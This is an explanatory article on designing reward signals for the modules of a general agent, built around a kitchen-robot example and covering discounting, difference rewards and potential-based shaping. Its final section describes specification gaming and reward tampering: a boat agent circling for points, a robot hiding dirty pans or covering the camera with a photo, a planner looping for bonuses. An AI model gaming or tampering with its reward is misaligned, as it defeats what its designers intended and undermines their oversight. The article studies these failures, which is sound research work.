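# Designing rewards for the separate abilities of a general agent

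## Reward signals, agents and their parts

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score called the reward signal, and adjusts itself to increase its total score over time. Researchers have built agents that play Go and chess, and others that pick up objects with a robot arm.

A general agent would handle many kinds of task instead of one game. It would need to recognise objects, remember where they are, move about, plan, and find things out. Its designers could train the whole agent on one reward and let these abilities develop as by-products, or they could give separate rewards to the parts that handle abilities such as vision and movement. Whether separate rewards work depends partly on distinctions that everyday words such as "reward" and "memory" blur.

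### A robot in a kitchen

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical robot whose single goal is to keep a kitchen clean. At each time step the robot receives an observation, such as a camera image, and produces an action, such as a motor command. Everything outside the decision-making part counts as the environment, including the robot's own arms and cameras. The reward also comes from the environment, and the paper suggests that a person who inspects the kitchen now and then could supply it. *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (Sutton, 2022) likewise places the source of the reward outside the agent's direct control. A robot that could set its own reward would have no reason to clean the kitchen.

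The robot's training aims at the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counted for less. For three steps the return is

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3$$

where γ (gamma), the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the sink is full of dirty pans. The robot lifts them onto a clean counter, which makes the kitchen look worse and brings a reward of −2. It scrubs the sink, for +1, and then washes the pans and puts them away, for +10. With γ = 0.9 the return is −2 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 7. Had the robot wiped the table for +3 and then stood still, its return would have been 3, so washing the pans is better. With γ = 0.5, though, the pans bring only −2 + 0.5 + 2.5 = 1, and wiping the table wins. The kitchen and the rewards are the same in both cases, and the best behaviour is different.

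A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. It may be a fixed table of responses or a large neural network, and it may give probabilities instead of a single action. A value function estimates the return to expect from a situation or an action. When the pans are all over the counter, the rewards still to come are 1 and 10, so the return is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. A messy counter can therefore have a high value even though the step that produced it had a negative reward. The robot receives its rewards, but it has to learn its value function from experience, and the estimate can be wrong. Sutton compares the estimate to an intuition, a quick assessment that comes without its justification.

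The same terms apply to chatbots. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on training language models with people's judgements, the policy is the language model. The reward comes from a separate trained network, the reward model, which scores the language model's outputs. One common algorithm, PPO, adds a learned value function that estimates how good each token (a word or piece of a word) is.

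### Rewards, losses and metrics

A loss function measures error, and training reduces it. Suppose the designers have ten thousand photographs of plates, each labelled "clean" or "dirty". The loss measures how far the robot's guesses are from the labels. Because the right answer is known for every photograph, the training procedure can work out which way to adjust each guess. A reward carries much less information. If the inspector gives the kitchen 4 out of 10, the score doesn't show which motor command went wrong or which would have been better, so the robot has to try something else and compare the scores.

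Reinforcement-learning code often contains a quantity with the name "loss" as well, which confuses newcomers. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of a tutorial on policy optimisation, gives the simplest version. The program takes the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to each action, multiplies it by the return of the whole attempt in which the action occurred, averages the results and reverses the sign:

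$$L = -\,\text{mean}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\; G\big]$$

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action *a* in situation *s*. A small step that lowers L shifts the policy towards actions from attempts that went well. But the data come from the current policy, so they are out of date as soon as the policy changes, and L does not approximate the expected return. OpenAI concludes in its tutorial that the loss "means nothing", and warns that a program can, and usually does, drive L down without limit on one batch of data while the agent's performance collapses.

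That is a little strong. The roboticist Eric Jang points out in *rl qa* (2021) that L is still a loss that trains a network, given the parameters and the data, with the annoying requirement that someone collect new data after each update. He agrees that, in practice, L does not measure the policy's performance. A falling loss is therefore poor evidence that the policy is leaving the kitchen cleaner.

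An evaluation metric is the score that people use to judge the trained agent. *$\pi_{0.5}$* (2025) reports a test of robots in three real homes not used in their training. The robots had to put items in a drawer, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink, and their score was roughly the percentage of steps they completed. Putting half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%. A designer could turn such a rubric into a reward, but training would then reinforce any behavior that exploits its flaws, and the agent could score well without doing what the designer intended (specification gaming).

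### The goal and the signal

The designer of the kitchen robot wants a clean kitchen, but the robot's training uses a number from an inspector who looks at some surfaces on some days. An experiment by Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, shows that the best reward signal is not always the most faithful copy of the goal, so a difference between the two is not always a defect.

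Their simulated agent moves around a 6 × 6 grid with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box stays half open for one step, and the agent has to eat during that step because the food then escapes. The researchers' goal, which they call fitness, is the number of meals the agent eats in its lifetime. They tried 54,000 reward functions, each assigning numbers to combinations of hunger and box states, and measured how many meals a learning agent ate under each.

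In the more interesting version, the agent lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes are empty for the first 10,000. The obvious reward function rewards only eating. The best one found by the search also rewards eating (0.5 with both boxes open, 0.3 with one), but it penalizes hunger by 0.05 a step in most situations and by only 0.01 when a box is half open. A hungry agent is therefore penalized less when it opens boxes, even empty ones. It learns where they are and how to open them, so it is ready when the food arrives. Averaged over 200 sampled environments, agents with this reward ate more than agents with the best reward based on eating alone, which mostly stayed beside one box and waited for it to close.

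Rewarding box-opening could also be overdone, as some of the other reward functions produced agents that kept both boxes open even more of the time and did not stop to eat.

The search over 54,000 reward functions worked because this is a toy world, where the researchers could compute fitness exactly and run the simulation as often as they liked. Nobody could run such a search in a real kitchen, but the same distinction applies there. The designer judges the agent by the goal at the end, while the agent learns from the reward signal along the way. The discount factor is also part of how the agent learns. Barto and colleagues used γ = 0.99 in their agent's learning rule, but their fitness score counted a late meal as much as an early one.

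### Abilities and modules

Suppose the owner asks for the whisk, and the robot goes straight to the drawer where it put the whisk yesterday. The owner can tell that the robot has a memory, in the sense that matters to her, without knowing how it works inside. Memory in this sense is an ability of the whole agent. Silver and colleagues use the word this way when they list the abilities a cleaning robot would need, all of which show up in behaviour: perception to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, memory to recall where the utensils are, and even social intelligence to encourage children to make less mess.

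The robot may also contain a component that stores the positions of objects and returns them on request. This component is a module, a separable part of the system that can receive its own training signal. Engineers might well call it "the memory" too.

An agent can have an ability without having a separate module for it. Sutton proposes a model of an intelligent agent with four main components: perception, a policy that reacts quickly, a value function, and a transition model that predicts what would follow from an action. Short-term memory is part of perception rather than a separate component. Perception keeps a summary of what has happened so far and updates it using the latest observation and action. For a program that plays Atari video games, the summary may be just the last four frames of video and the most recent action.

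The module can also exist without the ability. A robot could have a store of positions that always returns the correct drawer, but a policy that never consults it. A reward for correct answers would give the store the maximum score even as the robot wandered from drawer to drawer.

A designer who wants to "reward memory" therefore has to decide whether to reward the ability or the module. Giving the robot a point for each whisk it fetches rewards the ability, but fetching also requires vision and a working hand, so the robot scores zero if it fumbles the grasp, even when it remembered the right drawer. Giving a point for each correct answer from the memory store rewards the module. This score depends much less on the robot's other parts, but it measures something the owner does not directly care about.

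In robots now used in research, an ability that seems to belong to one module can depend heavily on another. A vision-language-action model is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines two of them, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Each has a backbone, which is a network for images and text, and an action expert, a module that generates the movements. The action expert receives information about the scene and the instruction only through the backbone's output, so picking up the right object, which looks like a motor skill, depends in good part on the backbone. If the backbone confuses the cup with the bowl, training the action expert alone cannot recover the lost information.

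### Four ways to train a module

The simplest method is to give every module the global reward, which scores the whole agent on the task its designers care about. The vision module, the store of positions and the arm controller all receive the inspector's score. Designers don't have to create separate rewards, and no module can increase its reward by making the kitchen worse. However, this method makes credit assignment difficult, which means it is hard to work out which decision or module caused the result. If the arm controller performs well but the vision module mistakes dirty plates for clean ones, both may get a 3. Learning is still possible in principle. If each module varies its behaviour and tracks which variations tend to precede higher rewards, it can gradually separate the effect of its own choices from the noise created by the other modules, but this can take a very large number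 of trials.

A local reward goes to one module only. The vision module might earn a point for each plate it classifies correctly, whatever the arm then does with the plate. Feedback is quick and concerns the module's own work. Silver and colleagues observe that a designer can, in principle, encode any behaviour by choosing a reward specifically to induce it, and they give correct object identification as an example. A module with a local reward is in effect a small agent whose environment includes the rest of the robot, so its environment changes whenever the other modules learn. The designer also has to decide what each part should do and express it as a number.

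Self-supervised learning needs neither rewards nor human labels. The module learns by predicting one part of its data from another, such as the next frame of a video or the next word of a text. In the kitchen, each predicted frame can be checked against the one the camera then records. Silver and colleagues, who favour reward, acknowledge how well this has worked for language, where predicting text has brought progress on parsing, summarising and dialogue, which researchers used to treat as separate problems. Robot builders use prediction too. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that many of these models forecast future observations as well as choose actions. However, a module can learn to predict things that don't help with its task. It might forecast the flicker of the kitchen light correctly, for example, but that may well be useless for washing up.

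Finally, a module can learn from gradients passed back from other modules. For each adjustable number in a network, a gradient measures how much the error would change if that number rose slightly. If the vision module feeds the arm controller, the training procedure can trace the controller's error back through the connection and adjust the vision module too. The vision module then needs no target of its own, and it gradually learns whatever helps the arm controller. End-to-end training does this for all the parts together, using one final objective.

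Such gradients can interfere with the backbone's training. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) addresses this problem in the case where engineers attach a new action expert, whose parameters start out random, to a backbone that has already learned a great deal about images and language. It uses a stop-gradient, which passes the backbone's output forward unchanged but blocks the error from travelling back, so the action expert can use the backbone without altering it. According to the paper, this makes sense only if the backbone also learns to predict actions directly, as part of its language output, because otherwise it would not learn what it needs for controlling a robot.

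*LabVLA* (2026) describes the same remedy in a model for robots in scientific laboratories. Gradients from the action expert made the backbone worse at following instructions and at picking out rare instruments, so the engineers blocked them and kept training the backbone on its own prediction losses. In these reports, teams describe their own systems, and the cases involve an untrained module joined to a pretrained one, so they don't make a general argument for training parts separately. The signals are also all losses with known targets, which are easier to obtain than rewards. But the reports do show that engineers have to choose among training signals, and that a module may do best with a mixture.

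Silver and colleagues would prefer not to start from the parts, because they think that one reward for the whole agent is enough and that integrating separately built abilities is an unsolved problem. Anyone who does start from the parts has to answer whether the kitchen robot's parts would add up to a general agent if each had the right reward, and whether anyone can write those rewards.

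## What makes a reward right for one part of an agent

A reward for the kitchen robot's vision module or arm controller has to meet four conditions. First, a reward function has to be able to express the task. Second, a person or sensor has to be able to measure the reward while the robot works. Third, a change that raises the module's reward should also raise the global reward. Fourth, the module has to be able to learn from the reward in a realistic number of attempts. A reward can easily meet some of these conditions and fail others, and fixing one failure often makes another condition harder to meet.

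### Tasks that no reward expresses

A reward function usually takes the current state of the environment and the current action and returns a number. Such a function is called Markov because it ignores earlier events unless the state records them. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks these functions can express. They imagine a designer who knows which policies she would accept and has to choose a reward function for a learner. Her function expresses the task if all the acceptable policies earn the same return and every other policy earns less. They proved that some tasks have no such function, and that some rankings of policies or of sequences of events can't be expressed by a Markov reward either.

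In one example, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, and any of the four directions will do. The reward function receives the agent's square and current move but not its previous move, so its inputs don't show whether the agent has turned.

Another example requires the agent to take each of two actions in exactly one of two places, and a kitchen version makes the proof short. Suppose the robot prepares food on the left chopping board and then on the right one. It should put meat on one and vegetables on the other, and the owner doesn't mind which is which. The reward depends only on the board and the food the robot puts on it. Write L for rewards on the left board and R for rewards on the right. Then

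$$[L_{meat} + R_{veg}] + [L_{veg} + R_{meat}] = [L_{meat} + R_{meat}] + [L_{veg} + R_{veg}]$$

The two acceptable arrangements are on the left side of the equation and the two contaminated ones are on the right. Each side contains the same four numbers, so the acceptable arrangements cannot both earn more than the contaminated ones. Discounting multiplies every R by γ, which doesn't affect the comparison. The designer could give 1 point for meat on the left and 1 for vegetables on the right, but then the opposite arrangement, which is just as hygienic, earns 0, and both contaminated arrangements earn 1.

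The designer can easily fix this case by including what is already on the left board in the state and rewarding the robot for putting something different on the right. The failure came from the limited information available to the reward function. This is a concern with modules because a local reward often depends only on the module's own inputs and outputs.

Some of the counterexamples are less worrying. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses one in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can separate the two policies, but few designers would care about the difference.

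Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that determines whether a suitable reward function exists for a task in a finite environment with known rules, and constructs one if it does. They ran it on random tasks, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward function, and the proportion that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but none that works in all of them, which complicates training modules separately. The vision module's environment includes the arm, so a reward that works with one arm may not work with its replacement.

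Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some reward function makes that policy optimal. They consider making the desired policy optimal too weak a test of a reward, because training in a complicated environment rarely finds the optimal policy. The reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly.

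Most tasks that combine several goals fail the stricter test. Suppose the owner scores the robot separately on glasses and on pans, and cares about whichever score is lower. One policy averages 10 on glasses and 0 on pans, another averages 0 and 10, and a third averages 4 on both. The owner prefers the third. But if the designer adds the scores, the totals are 10, 10 and 8, and giving one score more weight only widens the lead of one of the lopsided policies. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the designer's ranking only when that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the separate rewards. They get similar negative results for most risk-averse goals, and for instructions about what the agent could do, such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". A reward that gives several numbers per step can express more tasks than one that gives a single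 number. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that for any given set of deterministic policies, degenerate cases aside, some reward of this kind picks out that set.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that a designer who writes a single reward for a goal as broad as a good life has to be able to compare everything with everything else, including happiness with justice. This problem seldom arises with labelling a plate or gripping a cup. For most modules, expression is probably the easiest of the four conditions to meet. "One point for each correct label" is easy to write, and its problems concern the other three conditions.

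### Measuring the reward

Someone still has to assign the scores, and Abel and colleagues repeat a remark by Michael Littman and his co-authors that it is hard to choose a sensible score for a scuffed wall or a dropped clean fork. They also cite experiments in which the scores people gave a learner depended on its whole policy, not just its current state. For example, an inspector might be generous about a half-clean sink in the robot's first week and strict about it in the tenth, whereas a Markov reward function would give the sink the same score each time.

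Some of a module's errors are also much easier to see than others. If the vision module labels a wine glass as steel, the arm grips too hard and breaks it. If it labels a steel bowl as glass, the arm handles the bowl gently and nobody notices. A reward based on visible accidents would count only the first kind of error. To catch both, a person has to compare the module's labels with the objects.

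Designers can adapt the reward to what the agent can observe. Agogino and Tumer (2008), in *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments*, did this for simulated rovers that did not always move as intended. In their harder, changing environment, their method of comparing candidate rewards was about a hundred times faster than running the full simulation for each one. When designers cannot measure the right quantity at all, they use a measurable stand-in, called a proxy reward. Training may then raise the proxy without raising the quantity it stands for.

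### Agreement with the global reward

Suppose the robot has to wash 10 glass items and 90 steel ones. A labeller marks each item as glass or steel, and the arm handles items marked glass slowly and items marked steel fast. The global reward is +1 for each item cleaned, −20 for each breakage and −0.1 for each steel item the arm handles slowly. The designer is choosing between two labellers.

| | Glass called steel | Steel called glass | Accuracy | Global reward |
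|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | 3 (all break) | 0 | 97% | 97 − 60 = 37 |
| Labeller B | 0 | 10 (all slow) | 90% | 100 − 1 = 99 |

With a local reward of one point per correct label, training would favour A, which is much worse for the kitchen.

Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, have a term for the property that this local reward lacks. They study systems of many learning agents, each with its own private reward, and a global reward G that rates the whole system. Let z stand for the choices of all the modules together. The arm's choice here is its rule for handling each label, so it stays the same when the labels change. The reward g for module i is factored if, for any z and z′ that differ only in module i's choice,

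$$g_i(z) \ge g_i(z') \iff G(z) \ge G(z')$$

This condition requires the module's reward and the global reward to rank the module's choices in the same order, whatever the other modules are doing. Accuracy fails this test because it ranks A above B, while G ranks B above A.

The designer could repair the local reward by penalising each error by the amount it lowers the global reward. Labelling a glass as steel then loses 21 points (the lost +1 and the −20), and labelling a steel item as glass loses 0.1. Labeller A now scores −63 and B scores −1. Each score equals that labeller's global reward minus 100, so the local and global rewards agree.

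They agree only for this arm. Suppose an engineer fits a softer gripper that breaks a mislabelled glass just one time in a hundred. Each of A's errors now loses 0.21 points on average, so A scores 99.37 while B still scores 99. A is now the better labeller, but the repaired reward, with its fixed penalty of 21, still ranks B higher. Plain accuracy, which ranked them wrongly before, now happens to rank them correctly. A designer therefore can't tell whether a local reward is factored by looking at the module alone.

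The definition also has two gaps. The first is that it concerns only the order of outcomes, whereas a learner maximises average reward. Skalse and Abate use the example of a choice between a certain 5 points and an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5. If the module's reward is the square root of the global score, it still ranks every pair of outcomes correctly, but the certain option now averages 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. The module therefore learns to take the certain option, although the designer wanted it to gamble.

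The second gap is that factored rewards can leave the whole system stuck. If each module makes the best choice available given what the others are doing, no module can raise G by changing alone, but two changing together still might. For example, the labeller may never report cracked glasses because the arm has no special grip for them, and the arm may never learn such a grip because the labeller doesn't report which glasses are cracked. Both modules have perfectly factored rewards, but neither can increase its own reward by changing first.

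### Finding one module's share of a common score

The simplest factored reward is the global reward itself, but the other modules make it noisy. Suppose a better labelling rule would add 1 point to the kitchen's score, while the other modules' trial and error makes the score vary with a standard deviation of 10. The labeller would need to try each rule about 800 times before the difference reached twice its standard error. With a standard deviation of 1, it would need to try each about 8 times. Tumer and Wolpert express this as a ratio they call learnability, which compares how much a module's reward changes with its own choice to how much it changes with the other modules' choices. With a shared reward, the ratio falls as the system grows.

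The difference reward keeps the agreement and removes much of the noise. It subtracts the score that the system would have had if the module had made some fixed default choice c:

$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i}, c_i)$$

Here z₋ᵢ stands for the choices of all the other modules. To see why the result is factored, compare two choices a and b that the module could make while the others stay as they are:

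$$D_i(a, z_{-i}) - D_i(b, z_{-i}) = G(a, z_{-i}) - G(b, z_{-i})$$

The subtracted term doesn't depend on what module i did, so it is the same in both cases and cancels, whatever default is used. The gap between a and b is therefore the same size under D as under G, so averages are also in the right order and the square-root problem doesn't arise.

In the washing-up example, suppose the default is to call everything glass. Nothing breaks, but 90 steel items go through slowly, so the kitchen earns 100 − 9 = 91. The difference reward is then 37 − 91 = −54 for labeller A and 99 − 91 = 8 for labeller B. If the default is instead to call everything steel, ten glasses break and the kitchen earns 90 − 200 = −110, so the rewards are 147 for A and 209 for B. B's reward is 62 higher than A's under both defaults.

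Now suppose that a floor-cleaning module adds anything from −50 to +50 to the same global score. A would receive 87 when floor cleaning goes well, and B would receive 49 when it goes badly, so the shared score can easily rank the worse labeller higher. The difference reward is unaffected, because floor cleaning adds the same amount to the actual and hypothetical scores.

The difference reward had a large effect in its inventors' own experiments. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari had 20 agents pack 20 items into as few bins as possible, with each agent choosing the bin for one item. After 200 steps, agents with a difference reward used an average of 3.52 bins, compared with 7.84 for agents with the shared reward. With the difference reward, 64% of runs came within one bin of the best result, while no runs with the shared reward did.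 Adding simulated annealing, a standard search method, raised the difference reward's share to 72% but left the shared reward's at zero. Simulated annealing without any learners averaged 6 bins, so using the shared reward was worse than using no learning agents, although the researchers had tuned the annealing more carefully.

The choice of default also affected the results. In a second task, simulated people each chose three of four music formats. A default of choosing no formats gave much worse results than a default of choosing all four, even though both produce factored rewards.

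Tumer and Wolpert also tested a version that subtracts the average result over the module's possible choices instead of the result of one default choice. The task was to pick the subset of faulty measuring devices whose errors best cancel out, with one agent deciding whether to include each device. With 1,000 agents, this version did up to twenty times better than a simple search. The version with a fixed default did not scale nearly as well.

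In these puzzles, a computer can calculate G for any arrangement of the parts. That isn't possible in the kitchen, where the robot washed the dishes with the labels it had and nobody saw what would have happened with other labels. The difference reward therefore replaces a learning problem with a measurement problem. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) states that the designer needs either the complete reward function or a simulator that can return to the same situation and run it again with the default action.

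This is hard to do for a module that acts early in a chain. The labels determine how the arm grips, and a broken glass may mean the robot spends the next five minutes sweeping. The hypothetical run has to include how all the other modules would have reacted to the default label, so the designer can't just delete the labeller's entry from a log and leave the rest unchanged. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, an early account of the theory, deals with this by resetting everything the agent's choice affects. The same requirement appears in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), which subtracts the result obtained without the agent. Its proof that the subtraction introduces no bias assumes that this result is independent of the agent's actions in the current attempt.

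When no simulator is available, researchers often use an estimate. They train a separate network, called a centralised critic, to predict the score from all the modules' actions, then compute the prediction again with one action replaced by a default. The default can be hard to choose when there is no obvious neutral action, as with an arm's motor commands. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) proposes drawing it at random from the agent's own past actions. With a critic, the module's reward is guaranteed to agree only with the predicted score, which can be wrong, especially for actions that nobody has tried.

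If all the modules are parts of one neural network, ordinary training may already do this. *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (2015) proves that its gradient method makes each unit of the network improve a difference reward without calculating the difference. However, gradients describe the effect of small changes, so they don't show what would happen if a module did something completely different.

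### Bonuses for progress

Even a noise-free reward may come too rarely to learn from. If the arm controller gets a point only when a cup reaches the rack, after several hundred motor commands, it could move aimlessly for a very long time before earning its first point. The natural remedy is to add small rewards for progress, which is called shaping.

A standard cautionary example is the program that Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained first to balance a bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. According to *Reward Shaping*, a set of reading notes by FF (2021), the program received a reward whenever it made progress towards the goal and no penalty for riding away, so riding in circles earned more reward than arriving. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) instead attribute the problem to a bonus for staying upright,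 which could add up to more than the reward for arriving. In both versions, the program can ride in a loop back to its starting point and end with a net gain in reward.

Suppose the bicycle starts 10 metres from the goal, rides until it is 8 metres away, and then returns to where it started. If it earns 1 point for each metre it moves closer and loses nothing for moving away, the loop earns 2 points, and the bicycle can repeat it forever. If it also loses 1 point for each metre it moves away, the loop earns a total of 0 points.

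Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be the distance to the goal with a minus sign. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward, which the course notes *Inverse RL* write as

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

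Over an attempt of T steps, with the usual discounting, almost everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

When the bonuses are added up, the potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the terms for the first and last states are left. The last state's term disappears if the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends, and discounting shrinks it towards zero in an attempt that never ends. That leaves the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't change. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best policy without the bonuses is still the best policy with them.

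*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, without further assumptions about the environment, adding any other kind of bonus may lead the agent to a policy that is not the best for the original task. A later paper, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022), extends the result by describing all the changes to a reward that leave the optimal policies unchanged.

A bonus can help an agent learn even if it doesn't change which policy is best. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial value estimates come from the potential. The bonuses therefore act as a first guess about which situations are promising. They speed up learning if the guess is good and slow it down if the learner has to correct the guess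 through experience.

Shaping is guaranteed only to preserve the best policy for whatever reward the designer started with, so a module's basic reward has to be factored before the designer adds bonuses. If the labeller's basic reward is accuracy, carefully designed bonuses will help it become accurate sooner, but the glasses will still break. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues therefore combine difference rewards with potential-based shaping in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*.

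### Rewards fitted to a limited learner

The arguments for difference rewards and potentials both start from the designer's goal and ask which changes to the reward are harmless. The optimal reward framework of Singh, Lewis and Barto asks instead which reward gives the best results when a particular agent learns from it. In symbols,

$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}\,[F(h)]$$

where h is everything that happens to agent A while it learns from reward r in an environment drawn from some range, and F is the designer's score for that history. In the boxes experiment F was the number of meals. The agent itself is part of the formula, so two agents with the same task can need different rewards.

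In that experiment, the best reward based on eating alone gave hungry steps a small negative value. This penalty compensated for the way the agent learned and had nothing to do with the goal of eating. Barto and colleagues point out that adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, so in theory hungry steps could have earned exactly 0, as long as eating earned correspondingly more. But the agent began with value estimates close to zero. When each hungry step earned a slightly negative reward, any action the agent had tried without finding food soon looked slightly worse than the actions it hadn't tried, so it kept exploring. The best reward with exactly 0 for hunger performed far worse than the best reward overall, and the researchers suspect this was because it lacked that push to explore.

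*Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2014) explains such results by separating two jobs of a reward. A reward evaluates policies by determining which ones count as better, and it guides the agent by shaping the estimates the agent acts on. An agent with unlimited knowledge and computing power could use the same reward for both jobs, but a limited agent may do better with a separate reward for guidance. The paper describes an earlier experiment by Bratman and colleagues in which agents had little computing time for each decision. An agent that spent part of that time improving its guidance reward did better, by the designer's score, than one that spent all of it planning ahead. The paper also extends the approach to teams whose members each learn their own guidance reward.

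They also criticise Wolpert and Tumer's work for ignoring the agents' limitations, which is a fair point about the third condition. A factored reward is a safe choice for a module that can find the best available policy, but a weaker learner may do better with a reward that sometimes conflicts with the global one. The designer can't tell which reward will work better by inspecting them, and has to train the module with each candidate and see how the kitchen turns out.

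A reward chosen in this way may also stop working when the module improves. Suppose the arm is four moves from the rack and plans only two moves ahead. Placing the cup earns 1 point and ends the attempt, but this is beyond the planner's range, so every move scores the same. The designer adds 0.1 for each move towards the rack but forgets to subtract anything for moves away. The planner now moves towards the rack as intended, since two moves forward earn more than one forward and one back. Once the rack is in range, it places the cup, for a total of 1.4 points. A planner that looks 1,000 moves ahead could instead earn about 50 points by moving back and forth without placing the cup, collecting 0.1 on every second move.

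## Proxy rewards and specification gaming

The planner that moves a cup back and forth is gaming a proxy reward, because its designer wanted the cup in the rack but rewarded moves towards it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that meets an objective as written without achieving the outcome its designer intended. Many researchers call this "reward hacking".

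*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes the standard example, an agent playing the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish a race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for completing the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect racing. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

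Krakovna and colleagues attribute the boat's behavior to the reward. The targets act as shaping bonuses that aren't based on a potential function, so the boat can gain reward by going in a loop, as the bicycle did. The learning algorithm worked correctly, and a researcher who only wanted to compare algorithms could count the boat's behavior in the lagoon as a success. As with the planner, a weaker algorithm might never have found the loop.

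### Failures that look alike

A robot may leave a kitchen dirty because it failed at the task or because it gamed its reward. Suppose a program scores the robot's work from a photo of the counters. If the robot drops wet plates because it can't grip them, it has failed and gets a low score. Hiding the dirty pans in the oven would game the proxy, because the robot would get a high score without cleaning them.

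An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited them in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe its own rewards.

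When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. They don't count this as goal misgeneralisation, because the agent no longer did anything competently. By contrast, the agent that followed the wrong bot still steered skilfully round obstacles, and it scored lower than an agent that stood still. More varied training can fix the problem. In another of their experiments, an agent trained in 25-step episodes, with monsters nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, but agents trained in 100-step episodes did not.

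The essay *Reward Function Design* explains how an agent's choices can differ from what its reward function would favor. An agent that plans ahead judges its plans by its learned value function, which the reward function corrects only after the agent has acted. In the essay's example, an addictive drug would feel rewarding, but a person refuses it because they expect the consequences to be bad.

In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish changing the reward function itself from changing the information that reaches it. A robot could change the function by rewriting the scoring program, or change the information by taping a photograph of a clean counter over the camera. The line between tampering and gaming is blurry, since hiding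 pans in the oven also keeps information from the camera. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, say that tampering can count as a special case of reward hacking, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that it can count as goal misgeneralisation. A designer can reduce gaming with a better formula for the score, but this does nothing against an agent that can overwrite the score.

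### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse and colleagues asked when a designer can raise a proxy with no risk at all of lowering the true reward. They call the two rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_{proxy}(\pi) < J_{proxy}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{true}(\pi) > J_{true}(\pi')$$

Here J is the expected return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. Ties don't matter.

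Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable because a set of clean rooms with a higher proxy score is never worth less to the owner than one with a lower score. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic (true value 1) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (true value 2).

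But the two-room proxy is safe only if the robot either always or never cleans each room. If it can also choose at random, the proxy can rank a worse policy higher. Cleaning only the attic, every day, earns 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days in ten earns an average of 0.9 on the proxy but is worth 1.9 to the owner.

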